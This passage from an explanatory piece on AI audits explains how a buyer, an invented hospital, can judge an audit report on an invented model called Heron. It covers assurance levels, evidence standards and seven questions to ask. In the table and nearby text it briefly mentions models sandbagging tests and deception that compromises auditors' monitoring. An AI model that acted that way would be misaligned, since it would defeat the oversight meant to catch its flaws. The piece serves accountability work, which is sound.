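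A third reply is that evidence against the developer's own interest is credible, since few companies would invent a failure. When Anthropic disclosed a fourth security incident that its own search had missed, readers had little reason to doubt that it happened. But this reply mostly helps readers of bad reports, and the hospital has a clean one. A developer can also admit only part of a problem, as Heron's maker could if it disclosed the score of 14 and withheld the 30. Some apparently damaging evidence may not even hurt the developer, because a high hacking score also advertises a capable model. A developer that has volunteered bad results many times earns some trust when it reports none, but a single audit cannot establish that record.

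Defenders of AI audits also point to financial audits, which investors rely on and which start from the client's own records. But financial auditors also write to the client's customers and watch the client count its stock. Under the PCAOB's *AI 23*, an interpretation of a US auditing standard, the scope of the audit is limited if the client prevents either step and the auditor finds no adequate substitute.

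The comparison therefore supports AI audits only if they include an equivalent step, such as running new tasks on the model or getting a bill from the cloud provider, rather than just reading the developer's documents. Financial audits are also weaker than their reputation suggests. Brundage and colleagues mention the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, and a lasting "expectations gap" between a public that thinks an audit rules out fraud and auditors who promise less.

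So the sceptic's second step is true of some audit reports but not all, and readers have to work out whether it is true of the one they are reading.

### Scales of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are the most detailed scale available. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

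| Level | Time | What the auditor gets | What the auditor does | What can still escape | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with filters on or off; written reasoning; statements from the company | Runs its own tests, reads documents, interviews key staff | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; possible now |
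| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs; records of computing, decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Repeats a sample of the company's tests, looks for sandbagging, checks that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models; training data; safety-related messages; any system or process | Monitors continuously and reviews major decisions as managers make them | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
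| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; hardware; the whole organisation | Sends several separate teams, inspects without warning, tests the hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable models generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Both levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, so they give little assurance against determined fraud. They can catch mistakes and sloppy work, and AAL-2 can also catch a company that reports only its favourable tests. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor.

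The scale's main weakness is that it ranks audits by effort and access, and nobody has established what share of flaws each level catches. The level also applies only to what the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues describe a common mistake, "portfolio blindness," in which the auditor examines the company's most visible or best-behaved system and readers take the result as a verdict on the whole company. They also warn that components that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may become unsafe when it is given tools and a long task. Apollo Research notes that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use it.

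Auditors do not always use the access they have (Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). The auditors of large online platforms had a legal right to all relevant data but ran few ambitious tests. If a team spends four months inside Heron's developer but reads only what staff recommend, it has excellent access but learns little that could contradict the company.

The Frontier Model Forum offers a more useful distinction here, between confirming the developer's work and testing the model by other methods. Confirmation can mean three things:

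- repeating the developer's tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a limit
- reviewing whether the tests measure the right thing, such as whether a hacking exercise needs real attack skills or just puzzle-solving
- reviewing whether the developer's conclusion follows from its evidence

Testing by other methods means that the assessor brings its own tasks or tries to break the safeguards as an attacker would.

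The Forum acknowledges that each kind of assessment has gaps. A review of test designs cannot catch errors made while running the tests. A review of the reasoning relies on documents that describe what the company intended to build. Outside testers vary in skill, and even experts can miss an attack. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that models near one may benefit from both.

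Suppose 10 percent of audited systems have a serious flaw, and that half of these flaws come from wrongly reported scores and half from tests that were too easy. An auditor who only repeats the developer's tests might catch 90 percent of the wrong scores but none of the easy tests, which is 45 percent of serious flaws overall. After a clean report, the chance of a serious flaw would still be 5.8 percent. Most of that remaining risk comes from easy tests, so repeating the same tests again would hardly reduce it.

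In notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck, of Redwood Research, distinguishes producing new facts from analysing other people's, and suspects that outsiders should produce only a small share of the relevant facts while companies report the rest. That may be realistic, but it makes it more important for readers to know where each fact came from. Buck also singles out conclusions, such as METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring, that readers have to take on trust because the report does not state the facts behind them.

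### What to write when evidence is missing

Financial auditors have firm rules for missing evidence. Under *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)*, issued by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, the wording of the auditor's opinion depends on what the auditor knows and how much of the accounts the problem could affect.

| | The problem is serious but contained | The problem is serious and widespread |
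|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion: the accounts are wrong |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" a stated matter. The US standard, the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, uses the same phrase and requires the auditor either to give an opinion in the report or to state there that they cannot.

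Suppose Heron's auditor examines five claims, and the developer withholds the logs for the claim that Heron's filters work equally well in every language. The auditor can give a qualified conclusion that accepts the other four. If the developer instead withholds the list of all its test runs, each of the five scores could be the best of several attempts, so the auditor should give no conclusion.

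Under IAASA's rules, an auditor whose access to evidence is restricted by managers first has to ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the board and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the gap in evidence is widespread, the auditor withdraws where possible and otherwise disclaims an opinion.

Three details of the standard would suit AI audits well. The report must explain why the auditor could not get the evidence. An auditor who gives no opinion on the whole may not approve a part of it in the same report, which stops a company from quoting only the favorable paragraph. The report must also state that the company engaged the auditor to audit the accounts, rather than that the auditor audited them. Under such a rule, Heron's maker could not advertise the model as audited.

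Withdrawal would work less well in a voluntary AI audit, because if the auditor leaves quietly, the public may never learn that the audit began. The contract should therefore let the auditor announce a withdrawal and explain it. Even then, an auditor who wants access to the next model has a reason to avoid a public dispute. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard cannot deal with this pressure.

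Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite the international and American versions of this standard. The Irish text is more cautious, because it requires sufficient evidence that the accounts are wrong before an auditor gives an adverse opinion. This seems the better rule for the auditor, since a company's refusal to hand over a log does not prove what the log contains.

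Readers can still infer something from a refusal. Suppose the chance of a serious flaw is 10 percent before the request, and that developers with such a flaw refuse such a request 60 percent of the time, while developers without one refuse 30 percent of the time. A refusal then raises the chance of a flaw to about 18 percent.

Organisations that score companies face the same choice. Buck points out that if they fill a gap with their best guess, any developer that is worse than the guess gains by staying silent. If they assume the worst, people with inside knowledge may stop believing the scores. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little, and this made the ratings less credible to some staff at Google DeepMind. An auditor who gives no conclusion avoids both problems, as long as buyers don't mistake that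 for a pass.

### Questions to put to a report

Suppose the hospital receives this summary, which is invented:

> An outside auditor spent three weeks in January 2027 examining the developer's claim that Heron cannot break into a well-defended computer network without expert help. The auditor picked 20 of the developer's 100 hacking tasks at random and reran them through an API, using the developer's settings, which allowed one attempt and no extra tools. All 20 results matched the developer's. Under the same settings, Heron completed one of ten new tasks. The auditor also read 40 transcripts and found nothing of concern. The developer declined to supply a list of its test runs. The auditor found no evidence that the claim is false.

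It sounds reassuring, and in Brundage and colleagues' terms it is roughly an AAL-1 audit. The hospital can test it with seven questions, in this order:

1. **What exactly is the claim?** Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, starts here too. The claim concerns well-defended networks, but the summary sets no limit on how many tasks Heron may complete, so it is unclear what result would have counted against the claim.
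2. **What did the auditor measure?** Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking this of any safety test, followed by which claims the measurement supports. Here the auditor measured what Heron does with one attempt and no extra tools, which supports a claim about careless attackers at most. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, also asks for the exact model version and a range of uncertainty, and the summary gives neither. One success in ten tasks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.
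3. **Who chose the evidence?** The auditor chose the 20 tasks. The summary does not state who chose the 40 transcripts, so the hospital should assume that the developer did.
4. **Would the report have read differently if the claim were false?** Heron completes 30 of the 100 tasks with ten attempts and a code editor, but only 6 without them. The auditor tested it without them. A version that stayed at 6 even with better tools would have produced the same summary.
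5. **What is missing, and does the conclusion allow for it?** The list of test runs is missing. The summary admits this, which is to its credit, but the conclusion ignores it.
6. **Who could put pressure on the auditor?** The summary is silent on who picked and paid the auditor and who could edit the text. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum is that the developer does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it and does not pay according to the result. The hospital should also ask about recent jobs and pending job offers, which Bak-Coleman says the check on employment in AEF-1 misses.
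7. **Does the report still apply?** Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they change. If the developer has since given Heron a code editor, this one has lapsed.

The fourth question matters most. If the answer is no, a perfectly independent auditor cannot rescue the report.

Suppose the hospital roughly estimates a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw: 2 points for misreported scores, 5 for tests that were too weak and 3 for a worse run that the developer left out. If nine of the 100 reported results were wrong, rerunning 20 at random would expose at least one of them about 88 percent of the time. The audit therefore removes most of the 2 points but none of the other 8. After reading the report, the hospital should still estimate about an 8.4 percent chance of a serious flaw.

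On this evidence, the auditor should have written that the sampled scores were correct for one attempt without tools, and that it could not conclude whether Heron can break into a well-defended network. The hospital can ask the developer for the two things that would change this: a rerun with ten attempts and a code editor, and the full list of test runs, matched against the cloud provider's bill. If those checks also caught about 90 percent of the flaws they looked for, a clean result would lower the hospital's doubt to about 1.1 percent.
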